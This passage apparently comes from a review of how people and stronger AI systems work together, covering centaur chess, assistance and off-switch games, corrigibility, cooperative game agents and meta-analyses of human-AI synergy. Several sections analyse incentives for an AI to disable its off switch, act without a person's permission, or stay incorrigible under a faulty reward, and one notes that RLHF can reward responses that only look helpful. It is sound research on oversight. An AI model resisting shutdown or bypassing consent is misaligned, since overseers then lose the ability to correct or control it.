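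As engines improved, draws made such contributions hard to see. By 2015, Nickel was writing about the "draw problem" in correspondence chess. In the 2014 freestyle tournament, 72.5% of the games between centaurs were drawn, and he thought better hardware was reducing the differences between teams. If centaurs drew 95% of their games against engines and won two-thirds of the rest, they would score 50.8%, a lead of about six rating points. It would take some 700 games to distinguish that score from an even contest, more than any tournament would include, so a person might still be adding something without the results showing it.

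### Where the chess analogy fails

In 2016, the US deputy defence secretary, Robert Work, borrowed the term "centaur" from chess to describe "centaur warfighting". The comparison leaves out most of what makes chess unusual. The rules fix the goal before the game begins, so an engine never has to find out what its partner wants. The person and the engine also see the same board, and Kasparov calls chess a "100 percent information game". Once the engine chooses better moves, the person has no private knowledge to contribute, unlike a radiologist who knows what a patient's family wants. Chess therefore probably understates what a weaker partner can add in work where goals are unclear or information is scattered.

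Chess also limits how well a team can do. If good play by both sides leads to a draw, a team that already plays almost perfectly has nothing more to gain from a person, whereas a team looking for a new drug is far from any such limit. Freestyle players also used engines that programmers had built to win games rather than to work with a partner. Researchers later trained some engines to work with weaker partners.

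In another respect, chess makes teamwork with a stronger machine look too easy. A game ends within hours in an undisputed win, loss or draw. Stephen could play hundreds of practice games and learn which openings worked and which engine to doubt in which position. A company that follows an AI's advice on a merger may wait years for the outcome, and will still not know how the alternative would have turned out. Its managers would have far fewer chances to learn when to overrule the AI, the skill that made the amateurs' process succeed.

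## 2016 to 2025: assistants that defer because they do not know the goal

Outside games like chess, the person usually knows something about the goal that the AI doesn't. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) made this difference in knowledge the AI's reason for assisting.

They described a game, now usually called an assistance game, between a person and an AI. Both players receive the same reward, which depends on the person's preferences, θ, and only she knows θ. The AI starts with a probability for each possible θ and updates these probabilities as it watches what she does. It does not adopt her preferences. If she makes coffee every morning, the AI should learn to bring her coffee, not to want coffee itself.

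In one example, a person and an AI make office supplies. Each paperclip is worth θ to the person and each staple is worth 1 − θ, where θ lies between 0 and 1. She goes first and can make two items. The AI then makes either 90 items of one kind or 50 of each. It is at least 45 times as productive as she is, but it has to learn what to make from her two items.

Suppose θ is 0.49, so she slightly prefers staples. If she makes two staples, they are worth 1.02 to her, but an AI that expects her to make whatever she likes best concludes only that θ is below 0.5. It takes the average of that range, 0.25, and makes 90 staples, worth 45.9 to her. If she makes one of each, she gives up 0.02, but the AI concludes that she values the two about equally and makes 50 of each, worth 50. So she does better by choosing an informative example than by choosing the one she likes best.

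The AI in this game assists because it lacks information about the goal, regardless of its skill at the task. The person's role is demanding, since she has to know her preferences and act in a way the AI can interpret. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues calculated the best strategies for two players who had agreed on them in advance, and conceded that real people and AI systems could not do this. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) shows how both players can learn near-optimal strategies over repeated rounds, but the person has to follow a learning algorithm too.

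### The off-switch game

An AI with a fixed goal has a reason to disable its off switch, because it cannot reach the goal if someone turns it off. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) asked whether uncertainty about the goal removes that reason. In their game, the AI has one possible action and does not know its value to the person. The AI can act at once, switch itself off for a payoff of 0, or defer by proposing the action and letting the person allow or block it.

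If she always judges correctly, deferring is never worse than the other two options. She allows the action when it is good for her and blocks it when it is bad, and those are the results the AI is built to pursue. Deferring is strictly better whenever the AI thinks the action could be good or bad for her.

People make mistakes, though. Suppose the action is worth +10 with probability *p* and −10 otherwise, and the person wrongly blocks a good action or allows a bad one with probability *e*. Acting at once is worth 10*p* − 10(1 − *p*) = 10(2*p* − 1). If the AI defers, a good action goes ahead with probability *p*(1 − *e*) and a bad one with probability (1 − *p*)*e*, so deferring is worth 10*p*(1 − *e*) − 10(1 − *p*)*e* = 10(*p* − *e*). Deferring is better than acting at once only if *e* is below 1 − *p*.

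| Probability that the action is good | Value of acting | Value of deferring if the person errs 10% of the time | Deferring beats acting if she errs less than |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 2 | 5 | 40% |
| 0.8 | 6 | 7 | 20% |
| 0.95 | 9 | 8.5 | 5% |

When *p* is below 0.5, the AI would do better to switch itself off than to act, and better still to defer if *e* is below *p*.

An AI that acts at once is wrong with probability 1 − *p*, so under this condition it should defer only if the person makes mistakes less often than that. The choice therefore depends on who can better judge whether an action is good for the person, not on who can better carry it out. While the AI knows little about her preferences, she is probably the better judge. As it learns more, deferring remains worthwhile only if she makes almost no mistakes.

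Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone. The car can be almost certain of what it should do, and the toddler is a very poor judge of its driving, so the car should not give the toddler an off switch. For less extreme cases, they assume that people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. In their formula, a person who errs 45% of the time when an action is worth ±1 would err 12% of the time at ±10. That favours deferring on important decisions, but people are not always so reliable when the stakes are high. The radiologists who looked for folded bowels in small children missed more than half of those who had the condition, even with the AI's output.

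Designers could make the AI defer more by keeping it less certain about what people want, but it would then ignore good evidence and be less useful. In simulations, this loss was larger when the AI had more actions to choose from. Whether the AI should defer also depends on how much each question burdens the person. With *p* at 0.95 and a person who never errs, deferring is worth 9.5 and acting is worth 9, so the AI should stop asking if the burden of each question outweighs that 0.5 difference. *The Oversight Game* (2025) examines when to use human oversight if people can provide only a limited amount.

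### What blind obedience costs

An off switch only lets the person block an action. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies an AI that receives orders and may disobey them. The AI uses all the person's orders so far to estimate her preferences, then takes the action that is best according to that estimate. If its model of her is correct, the best version of this AI does at least as well on average as one that follows every order, and it does better unless she always gives the best order.

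As this kind of AI learns more, it ends up following only the orders that are right. The person who gives the worst orders gains the most from this in the long run. But her orders are poor evidence of what she wants, so the AI needs more of them before it can help her much.

The result depends on whether the AI's model includes everything the person cares about. Suppose a self-driving car compares routes only by time and cost, and one of three routes is exactly halfway between the other two on both. No way of weighing time against cost makes the middle route better than both of the others. If the passenger orders the car to take it because it passes a friend's house, the car's model has no way to account for the order, and the car will override it.

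In simulations, an AI whose model left out some of the person's concerns obeyed too little, and sometimes did worse than an AI that always obeyed. An AI whose model included irrelevant features obeyed more than it needed to, but still did better than one that always obeyed. Milli and colleagues therefore recommended giving the AI too many features rather than too few.

Milli and colleagues also proposed a test for missing features. The AI obeys its first ten orders, and for each one it checks whether the preferences that best explain the order would have led it to the same choice. If they often would not have, its model is probably missing a feature, and it keeps obeying. In the simulations, this improved results when features were missing and did no harm when none were. They concluded that AI systems should eventually decide for themselves when to follow orders, but that for now designers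 should make them err on the side of obedience.

### When the AI has private information

The original off-switch game assumes that the person knows everything the AI knows. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) dropped that assumption in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* and found that an AI can then have a reason to bypass even a perfectly rational person.

In their example, a person wants to delete some files, and an AI obtains code to do it. Only the person knows whether her operating system is version 1.0 or 2.0, and only the AI knows whether the code is legacy (written for 1.0) or modern (written for 2.0). The four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

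| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the AI always asks before running the code, she learns nothing from being asked. On version 1.0, running the code is worth −1 on average, so she refuses and gets 0. On version 2.0, it is worth 2 on average, so she agrees. The average payoff over the four cases is (0 + 0 − 1 + 5)/4 = 1.

The human and the AI do better if the AI runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code. She then knows that any question is about modern code, and agrees only if she has version 2.0. This raises the average payoff to (3 − 1 + 0 + 5)/4 = 1.75. No other strategy does as well, so an AI that maximises the shared payoff will sometimes act without her permission.

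If the AI can tell the person everything it knows, always deferring to her is one of the best strategies. But Garber and colleagues showed that letting it tell her slightly more, without letting it tell her everything, can make it defer less. Giving her more information of her own can have the same effect. In a variant with three versions of the operating system, the AI always asks when she can see only the first digit of the version number. When she can see the whole number, the average payoff rises from 1 to 1.33, but the AI runs one type of code without asking.

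If one party knows everything relevant that the other knows, it can make the decision alone without any loss. An AI would therefore not need to defer to a person once it had learned everything relevant that she knows, including her preferences.

Garber and colleagues argue that a person may have reason to object to an AI even when it gets her a better result, because the payoff may not capture everything she cares about. She might, for example, dislike having anything run on her computer without her permission, even if it usually turns out well.

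*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proposes an AI that would always ask in such a case. "Corrigible" means that an AI lets people correct it or shut it down. This AI scores +1 for waiting and −1 for acting alone or switching itself off, and its designers rank that score above success at the task. In the file-deletion example, it would accept an average of 1 instead of 1.75. It defers because of this ranking, whether or not it is uncertain about the goal. The paper also proves that corrigibility does not guarantee a benefit to the person, so a corrigible AI can still be useless or harmful.

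### Carey's objection: the mistake the AI cannot see

These incentives all depend on the AI using a correct model to reason about its uncertainty. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows what can happen when a programmer makes a mistake in that model. In its example, the AI can take a safe action worth 1 to the person or a risky one worth either 2 or −50, with equal probability. The person knows which value the risky action has. But in one case out of ten, the AI's reward function has a sign error, so it calculates the −50 as +54.

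The faulty AI takes the risky action whatever she tells it, because both values it considers possible, 2 and 54, are higher than 1. In one game out of 20, she loses 50 as a result. This averages 2.5 per game, more than she can make up in the other games, where she gains at most 2. A shutdown command does not help her, because the faulty AI expects to do better by continuing, whichever preferences she has.

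Programmers could instead hard-code the AI to obey the shutdown command. The person can then order the safe action and shut the AI down if it does something else, for an average gain of 0.9. But the faulty version will avoid the situation in which the command works if it can. Rewarding the AI heavily for shutting down makes it shut down even when it is working properly.

Carey chose the numbers to make the failure obvious, so they don't show how often it would occur. The logical point is still sound. The theorems assume that the designers have made no mistakes, but people most need an off switch when the designers have made one. Carey wanted shutdown to depend on one small, verified piece of software rather than on the AI's whole model of human preferences.

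Milli and colleagues' ten-order test is a partial answer, since it can reveal that something is missing from the model. Carey considered the test but objected that an AI protected against some kinds of error remains incorrigible with respect to the rest. Later work found other sources of error. According to *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), an AI that infers preferences from behaviour generally needs the right assumptions about how the world responds to actions and how heavily the person discounts the future. Otherwise, the best actions under the inferred preferences may not be the best under the real ones. The paper adds that small errors in these assumptions would presumably cause only small differences.

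### AssistanceZero: helping to build an unknown house

For years, researchers could solve assistance games only in toy settings, with fewer than 20 possible goals. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, built one with more than 10^400 possible goals. In it, a person and an AI build a house together in a simplified version of the video game Minecraft, on a grid of 11 by 10 by 10 blocks. Only the person can see the plan for the house. Both players gain a point for each block placed or removed correctly and lose a point for each mistake.

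In this game, AI models that could see the plan finished about 80% of a house within three minutes, while people finished 25%. An AI without the plan had a harder task, because it had to work out the plan from what the person did.

Laidlaw and colleagues first tried a standard trial-and-error learning algorithm. Early in training, most of its guesses about where blocks belonged were wrong and lost points, so it learned to build almost nothing. Rewarding the AI only for its own blocks helped slightly, but they warned that this could be dangerous because the AI might gain by stopping the person from building.

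AssistanceZero separates predicting the plan from choosing actions. It extends AlphaZero, a program that learned to play chess and Go at a superhuman level by simulating possible sequences of moves. AlphaZero can do that because it is given the rules and what counts as winning. Unlike AlphaZero's, AssistanceZero's neural network has to predict which type of block belongs at each position and what the person will do next. The program uses these predictions to simulate the consequences of each possible action, and learns from the results.

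Training took far more games than people could play, so a simulated person took their place. Simulated builders that only maximised the score were much faster than real people and predicted people's actions poorly. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore recorded five people over 18 building sessions and made a model that combined imitation of their behaviour with some planning. It built houses at about a human pace.

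The paper compared AssistanceZero with two assistants that resemble common commercial products. One predicted the builder's next action and took it when confident, much as code-completion tools do. The other was also trained to imitate an expert human assistant. All three assistants worked with the simulated builder on houses outside the training set.

| Assistant | Building actions by the simulated person | Share of the house built by the assistant |
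|---|---|---|
| None | 245 | none |
| Prediction only | 240 | 2.3% |
| Prediction, then imitation of an expert | 241 | 2.9% |
| AssistanceZero | 179 | 26.0% |

Real people then built the same house five times, once for practice and once in each of four conditions in random order: alone, with the imitation-trained assistant, with AssistanceZero, and with an expert human assistant. They needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. They rated its helpfulness 3.1 out of 5 on average, compared with 1.7 for the imitation-trained assistant and 4.0 for the human expert. They particularly liked how AssistanceZero responded to corrections. When it had built the walls too high and the person broke one block, it removed the others in the row.

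The gap between the two AI assistants probably overstates the advantage of assistance games. The imitation-trained assistant had only nine recorded sessions with an expert to learn from, whereas companies train language models on far more examples. Laidlaw and colleagues also did not test an assistant trained on human ratings, because they saw no straightforward way to adapt that method to the game. The participants had a complete plan in front of them. Someone still deciding what she wants, as people often are at the start of a project, would give an AI much less to infer.

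### Language-model assistants learn the role from people

The AI assistants that most people use learned the role differently. In 2021, Askell and colleagues at Anthropic worked on making language models helpful, honest and harmless. Developers usually train such an assistant in three stages. The model first learns to predict text, then to imitate responses that people wrote in the role of an assistant. In the last stage, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare the model's responses, and developers train it to produce the kind those people prefer.

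An AI in an assistance game defers when it calculates that deferring is better, whereas a language model defers because its training examples and ratings favoured deferring. The language model does not need to calculate whether the person is the better judge, so it can stay in the assistant role for longer. For example, a model trained to ask before deleting files may go on asking even when it could predict the answer. But its training may not cover an unfamiliar situation, and it has no general rule like *e* < 1 − *p* to apply there.

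Laidlaw and colleagues point out two further weaknesses of RLHF. Raters can be fooled, so training can reward a response that only looks helpful, and this problem grows when the model is more capable than its raters. Raters also usually compare single responses, which gives the model little reason to ask a clarifying question that would help only later in the conversation.

Laidlaw and colleagues suggested training language models with assistance games instead. A simulated user would have a task that the model cannot see, the two would exchange messages, and a second language model would judge whether the task was complete. For programming, the goal could be a set of tests that neither the model nor the simulated user can see in full. The model would then have a reason to look for bugs that the user had not noticed. They outlined this scheme but did not try it.

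## 2019 to 2026: training strong AI to work with weaker partners

An AI given the right goal can still be a poor partner if its plans assume the person will act as well as it would. This mistake does little harm in a competitive game, because an opponent who plays worse than expected is easier to beat. In a cooperative game, a plan that depends on an excellent partner can fail when the partner is ordinary.

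*On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) tested this in a simplified version of the video game *Overcooked*. Two cooks put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, put it in a dish and deliver it. Each soup earns the team 20 points. The study used five kitchens that make coordination hard in different ways. In one, the cooks move around a ring and can block each other.

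Some agents learned by self-play, practising with copies of themselves, and others practised within a population of AI agents. Carroll and colleagues also recorded about 16 games between people in each kitchen. They used half of the recordings to train a simple imitation of human play, which served as a practice partner for another agent. They used the other half to train a second imitation, which stood in for a person in tests. The self-play agents scored very well with copies of themselves and far worse with the stand-in.

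Sixty people recruited online then each played all five kitchens with one type of agent. Teams with the agent trained on human play scored significantly higher overall than teams with either of the other agents. They led in three kitchens and roughly tied with the best alternative in the other two. The gap was smaller than in simulation, perhaps because real people learned to work around an agent's habits.

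Those habits could be rigid. In a kitchen with two pots, self-play agents had learned to use only one and waited beside it while the person filled the other. In the ring-shaped kitchen, they usually acted as if everyone would go the same way round, and kept colliding with the person until she gave way.

### Practising with varied partners

Recording people is slow, so researchers looked for ways to simulate a range of partners. *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (Zhang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) describes an influential method called fictitious co-play. Developers train several self-play agents from different random starting points and save a copy of each early, midway and late in training. A new agent then practises with all the copies, and the early ones serve as unskilled partners.

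Partners also differ in what they want. In some versions of *Overcooked*, onion soup is the most efficient dish, but a person who dislikes onions may still cook tomato soup. In an example from *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023), all the simulated partners had learned to make onion soup, and the agent trained with them spoiled the person's tomato soup. The paper therefore recommends simulated partners with varied preferences, including inefficient ones.

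Other researchers varied the partners' conventions, such as which way to go round the ring. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) trained an agent this way and tested it with 25 people in the ring kitchen. Its teams scored higher than the 3.25 that people averaged with an expert human partner, but the difference was barely statistically significant. *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (2026) used a variety of deliberately imperfect partners. In a test with 40 people, its agent scored higher and collided with people less often than the alternatives did.

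Most of these agents could work only in the kitchen where they had trained. Zhang and colleagues varied both the partners and the kitchens, and trained their agent to predict the game's next state, which requires some anticipation of the partner's move. In their study, 73 people played short games with this agent and five others. It scored highest in both test kitchens, although it had never trained in either and four of the others had. The players also rated it the most adaptable.

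This agent adjusts to its partner's skill. In one situation, it can either drop an onion in the nearest pot or finish filling another. The nearest pot is efficient if the partner keeps it supplied, and the agent usually chose it with a well-trained partner, but with a poorly trained one it preferred to finish the other pot so that at least one soup would start cooking. With people, its estimates of skill only loosely matched their self-reported experience.

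### Maia, an engine that imitates people

Chess offers far more data on how people play. Maia, first released in 2020, is a family of engines trained to predict the move a person of a given rating would make, rather than the best move. According to *Modeling the Centaur* (2024), it predicts more than half of human moves correctly, in a game that averages over 30 legal moves per turn. *Chessformer* (2026) introduced the latest version, Maia-3, which was trained on online games with every skill level equally represented. *Matilda* (2026) calls it the most accurate current predictor of human moves.

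Predicting moves is only part of imitating a person. *Toward Modeling Player-Specific Chess Behaviors* (2026) points out that the usual accuracy score does not capture how much people's choices vary. A model could match most of a player's moves and still blunder in different places. Allie, another engine trained on human games, provides better evidence of human-like strength. *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search* (2024) reports that in online games against people rated from 1000 to 2600, Allie came within 49 rating points of their level on average.

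### A game in which a coin decides who moves

Human–engine chess teams had used engines built to win. *Chess variation entropy and engine relevance for humans* (2025) found that the sequences such engines recommend are often too hard for most players to carry out. In *Designing Skill-Compatible AI* (2024), Hamade, McIlroy-Young and colleagues instead built engines to reach positions that a weaker partner could take over, and tested these engines in two team games.

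In the tag-team game, each side has a strong engine and a weak one. Before every move, a coin flip decides which engine plays, and the two cannot consult each other. In "hand and brain", which people also play, the strong engine names a type of piece, such as a knight, and the weak engine chooses a move with a piece of that type.

The weak partner on both sides was a version of Maia that imitates players rated 1100, roughly the 20th percentile on the website Lichess. One team's strong engine was Leela, limited to a strength of about 3050, which is still superhuman. The other team had one of three new agents:

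- The tree-search agent explores possible continuations using only Maia's predictions and evaluations, so it assumes that everyone plays like Maia.
- The look-ahead agent considers who might make the next two moves. Two coin flips have four equally likely outcomes, so it simulates all four for each promising move, has Leela evaluate the resulting positions, and picks the move with the best average. In hand and brain, it averages over the moves Maia might make with each type of piece.
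- The self-play agent starts as a copy of Leela and trains further on 10,000 games between mixed teams of Leela and Maia.

The table gives each agent's share of the points, counting a draw as half a win. The last column gives the tag-team versions' share in ordinary chess, without partners. A second Maia in the strong engine's place serves as a comparison.

| Strong engine | Tag team against Leela's team | Hand and brain against Leela's team | Alone against Leela |
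|---|---|---|---|
| Tree search | 56.5% | 60% | 0.5% |
| Look-ahead | 66.5% | 55–57% | 14% |
| Self-play | 55% | 55–56% | 12.5% |
| Maia | 7.5% | 27.5% | 0% |

The look-ahead agent's team scored about two-thirds of the points against a team led by an engine that easily beats the agent when both play alone. The row for Maia shows that being weak, or similar to the partner, is not enough to get this result. Skill-compatibility is therefore a separate ability from playing strength, at least with this partner.

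### How its moves helped one partner and misled the other

Hamade and colleagues measured how much each move reduced a team's chance of winning. In the tag-team games, the look-ahead agent gave up 1.37 percentage points per move, compared with 1.16 for Leela, so its own play was 0.21 points worse. But its partner gave up only 3.37 points per move, while Leela's identical partner gave up 4.21, a gain of 0.84 points that was four times as large as the agent's own extra loss.

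Some of the gain came from the agent leaving its partner positions in which good moves were easier to find. After a move by Leela, the partner lost 1.88 points less if the agent had made their team's previous move than if the partner had made it. The rest of the gain came from the agent misleading its opponents. Leela's partner lost 1.38 points more when it moved right after the agent than when it moved right after the agent's partner.

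Testing two modified versions separated these effects. One looked only one move ahead, so it could set traps but not prepare positions for its partner. It scored 62.5%. The other assumed that Leela would always make the opposing team's next move, so it had no reason to set traps for the weaker opponent. It scored 57%. Most joint work has no weak opponent to trap, so 57% is a better guide than 66.5% to the benefit of skill-compatibility in such work.

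The agents with the best results did not always make their partner play better. In hand and brain, when the tree-search agent chose the piece, its partner made slightly worse moves than it would have made unaided. The agent won partly because its corrections left the opponents in positions where they made larger mistakes.

### Would it work with people?

Agents built for one partner did worse with another. A look-ahead agent built for the 1100-rated Maia saw its score fall to 53% when it played tag team with a 1900-rated version, while one built for the stronger partner scored 65.5%. Hamade and colleagues suspect that the first agent took too many risks to set traps that the stronger Maia on the other team avoided. A partner's style also mattered. The first agent scored only 44% with a weakened version of the engine Stockfish that played at about the 1100-rated Maia's level but in a very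 different way.

The results were more encouraging when the partners were 23 models of individual Lichess players. A look-ahead agent that used the standard Maia closest to each player's rating had a median score of 53.3% and clearly beat Leela's team with 18 of the 23 partners. Modelling each person separately might work better, but *Matilda* notes that this has required at least 5,000 games per player. Few workplaces have that many comparable records of one employee's decisions.

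All of these partners were engines, and Hamade and colleagues left tests with people to future work. Maia may also play less like a human in team games, which can reach positions unlike those in its training data. *Modeling the Centaur* checked this for another kind of team and found that Maia still preferred captures and checks, as people do, but did not show the human bias against retreating.

*Improving Human Performance with Value-Aware Interventions* (Narayanan, Panjwani and colleagues, 2026) reports the closest test with people. The chess engine Stockfish normally picks the move with the highest value if both sides play well from then on, while the paper's method, Valuemax, calculates that value assuming a person of a given rating finishes the game. Twenty club players played 600 games against a human-like engine, 30 each. Each game began from a position in which the researchers had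 already made one move, chosen by Stockfish, Valuemax or a model of human play.

Players rated below 2000 did significantly better after Valuemax's moves than after Stockfish's, the weakest by more than 35 percentage points. The choice of move made no difference at the highest ratings. These figures come from positions chosen because the model predicted a gap of at least 20 points. In simulations starting from 500,000 randomly chosen positions, the gap was just over 2 points for players rated 800 and about 0.3 for those rated 2400. Players had the move made for them, so the study does not show whether they would have accepted it as advice.

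In *Understanding Role Switching in Human-AI Collaboration through Multimodal Behavioral Signals* (Nargund, Caetano and colleagues, 2025), 21 people played hand and brain with a 1500-rated Maia, choosing their role each turn. Many felt that naming the piece gave them more control than choosing the move. Hamade and colleagues gave the piece-naming role to the strong engine, so people might find such a partner effective but controlling. This remains untested, because Maia was weaker than some of the players and wasn't trained for teamwork.

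### Language models that hand over work

Language models have a similar problem. Davidson, Fourney and colleagues (2025), in *The Collaboration Gap*, gave pairs of models a maze with half the squares hidden from each model, so they had to talk to find a route. Nearly all of the 32 models did worse paired with a copy of themselves than working alone. Some failures were basic, as when one model gave positions as row then column and the other read them as column then row.

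Much of the gap closed when a stronger model started the conversation before a weaker one took over. For example, o3 opened by setting out a coordinate system and asking for the missing information, which gave whichever model took over something to work from. All the partners were AI models. A better model alone may not solve the problem. In *Narrowing the Collaboration Gap, Probably* (2026), GPT-5.4-nano solved over 85% of mazes by itself but almost none when it exchanged unrestricted messages with a partner.

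A strong agent also has to recognise when its partner should move. *Who Takes the Lead?* (2026) put an agent and a person in a maze with a shared target. Models that were good at mazes almost always moved themselves when the person had no advantage, but involved the person in about 80% of first decisions when the person's route was shorter. The weakest of the four models did not distinguish between the two cases.

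### What holding back costs

An agent designed to work with a weaker partner should judge a move by what the partner is likely to do next. It should sometimes pass over the strongest move, but only if the partner is likely enough to take over. Suppose a difficult move gives an 80% chance of winning if the strong agent continues and 40% if its partner does, while a simpler move gives 75% and 60%. If the partner takes over with probability *q*, the chance of winning is (80 − 40*q*)% with the difficult move and (75 − 15*q*)% with the simpler one. The two are equal when *q* is 0.2. The simpler move is better in the tag-team game, where *q* is 0.5, but if the agent will finish the job itself, choosing that move lowers the chance of winning by 5 percentage points.

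A more skilled partner raises the threshold. If the chances after a handover were 70% for the difficult move and 72% for the simpler one, *q* would have to exceed 5/7, or about 0.71. Narayanan and colleagues found the same pattern when they simulated whole games with repeated help. Valuemax beat Stockfish when the AI made up to half of the moves for players rated 800, but only up to about 5% for players rated 2400. As the AI makes more of the moves, it can follow up Stockfish's choices itself.

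Holding back also takes a choice away from the partner. A doctor may prescribe a pill taken once a day instead of a slightly better one taken four times a day, because patients forget doses. But she can explain this, and a patient who reliably keeps to a schedule can ask for the better drug. The engines in the tag-team game could not communicate, so the weaker one did not have that option.

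## 2020 to 2026: experiments on people working with a stronger AI

In most experiments on people working with AI, the AI does not adapt to the person. It gives an answer, sometimes with a confidence score or an explanation, and the person decides. To find out how well this works, Vaccaro and colleagues searched 5,126 papers published between January 2020 and June 2023. They kept 74 that gave scores for the person alone, the AI alone and the two together. These papers contained 106 experiments and 370 comparisons.

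The experiments used different measures, such as the share of images classified correctly or the error in a predicted house price. To combine them, Vaccaro and colleagues converted each result to Hedges' *g*, which is the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely scores vary. Suppose 20 people working alone average 70 points on a test, 20 others with an AI average 75, and the standard deviation is 10. Dividing the 5-point difference by 10 gives 0.5. Small samples slightly exaggerate this number, so the formula multiplies it by 1 − 3/(4 × 38 − 1), or 0.98, where 38 is the number of people minus two, which gives a *g* of 0.49. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one.

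The table gives the average augmentation (the pair against the person alone) and synergy (the pair against the better of the two).

| | Comparisons | Augmentation (*g*) | Synergy (*g*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 370 | 0.64 | −0.23 |
| Person better alone | 121 | 0.40 | 0.46 |
| AI better alone | 249 | 0.74 | −0.54 |

If scores follow a bell curve, an augmentation of 0.64 means that the average person with AI did better than about 74% of people without it. But choosing the better partner and leaving the other out would have given better results on average than the pair did. (When the person is the better partner, augmentation and synergy are the same comparison. The small difference between 0.40 and 0.46 comes from the statistical model.)

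A stronger AI helped people more, but the pair fell further short of the better partner. This is partly because a person nearly always made the final decision, so the pair's score started from the person's own ability. Any useful advice therefore takes the pair above both partners when the person is the better one, whereas a person working with a better AI has to make up the whole gap between them before there is any synergy. Adding the sizes of the two effects in the last row gives a rough estimate of that gap, by which people made up a little more than half of it.

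Results varied widely around these averages. Of the 315 comparisons that measured decision accuracy, 44% showed some synergy. Researchers also seem to have been more likely to publish experiments in which AI helped people, so 0.64 may be too high. Vaccaro and colleagues found no such bias in the synergy results.

### Fake reviews and birds

Cabrera, Perer and Hong got contrasting results on two tasks while holding nearly everything else constant. They recruited people from the same pool, gave them the same interface and used an AI that was 73% accurate at both tasks.

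| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Person with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Classifying images of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

People judging reviews without the AI did little better than chance. With it, their accuracy rose 14 percentage points, but it would have risen 18 if they had accepted every answer the AI gave. When they overruled the AI, they were wrong more often than right.

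Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. This is plausible, but two tasks are not enough to test it. People's mistakes may also have differed from the AI's on the bird task but resembled them on the review task, which would have given people more to contribute on the bird task.

Telling people how confident the AI was, or why it had reached its answer, made no significant difference to synergy across the 106 experiments, but synergy did vary with the type of task. It was −0.27 when people chose between options or gave a number, and 0.19 when they created something, such as a text or an image. This difference was statistically significant, although the 0.19 comes from only 34 comparisons and the true value could be zero.

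### Generative AI and divided work

Most of the AI in those experiments classified or predicted things. The October 2026 update by Vaccaro and colleagues covers generative AI, and almost none of its 420 papers were in the earlier review. Its results are similar, with an augmentation of 0.53 and a synergy of −0.35. In the earlier review, average synergy rose from −0.56 for papers published in 2020 to 0.11 for those published in 2023. There is no sign in the newer estimate that this improvement continued, although the kind of AI also changed.

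The synergy figure is less certain than the augmentation figure. It comes from 171 comparisons in 54 of the 451 experiments, and researchers who test the AI alone may differ from those who don't. Removing eight unusual experiments shrinks the loss from 0.35 to 0.20. The review also excludes preprints, so results on new models take longer to appear in it.

AI agents did most of the reviewing. GPT-6.1 Sol screened 15,495 records, and GPT-6 Astra read the papers that passed, decided which to include and extracted the numbers. Vaccaro and colleagues checked samples of 30 papers at each stage themselves, and had Claude Fable 5.1 check separate samples of 30. Claude agreed with 90% of the screening decisions and 83% of the decisions to include a paper, and it found no wrong average, standard deviation or sample size. Even with no errors found in 30 papers, up to about 10% of all the papers could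 contain errors. The models may also miss the same errors, so Vaccaro and colleagues call for larger independent checks.

The update also found better results for both augmentation (*p* = 0.005) and synergy (*p* = 0.031) when the person and the AI handled different parts of the work. Vaccaro and colleagues ran many tests, including these two, without correcting for multiple comparisons. Researchers may also choose to divide the tasks that are easiest to divide, so the division itself may not explain the better results.

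Only three experiments in the 2024 review divided the work between the person and the AI in advance. In two of them, the AI was better than the person, and the two together did better than either alone. In the first, physical therapists commented on particular features of a patient's analysis, and the AI used their comments to make the assessment. The assessments were 93% accurate, compared with 75% for the therapists alone and 87% for the AI alone. In the second, an AI classified the images on which it expected to do better than a person and passed the rest to a person. Together they classified 84% of the images correctly, compared with 67% for people alone and 75% for the AI alone.

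In the third experiment, people edited summaries that an AI had drafted. The edited summaries scored 5.5 out of 7, better than the AI's 4.7 but worse than the 5.8 for summaries that people wrote themselves. Dividing the work can also produce a worse result than people working alone, as it did here when the AI, the weaker writer, wrote the first draft.

In MIT Sloan's *When humans and AI work best together*, Vaccaro says that organisations tend to overestimate how well their existing systems work, and recommends checking with randomised experiments.

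### Practice without answers

An experiment can make people look bad at using AI by giving them no chance to learn. In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human—AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) reanalysed the 74 papers from the 2024 review. A typical study gave participants one session of 30 cases, with no practice and no feedback on the right answers. Only 10 of the 74 studies included any condition with such feedback.

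| Synergy (*g*) | With feedback | Without feedback |
|---|---|---|
| All studies | 0.12 | −0.17 |
| Studies in which the AI explained its answers | 0.30 | −0.31 |

Overall, the evidence that feedback made a difference was weak. The data were only about 2.4 times as likely if feedback mattered as if it did not. That ratio was 21 among studies in which the AI gave explanations, but feedback made no clear difference when the AI gave none.

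Berger and colleagues argue that explanations help mainly when people can find out how reliable the AI is. Someone who reads a convincing reason for a wrong answer and never learns it was wrong may come to trust the AI too much. This could be why explanations alone made no difference in the original analysis, which combined studies with and without feedback.

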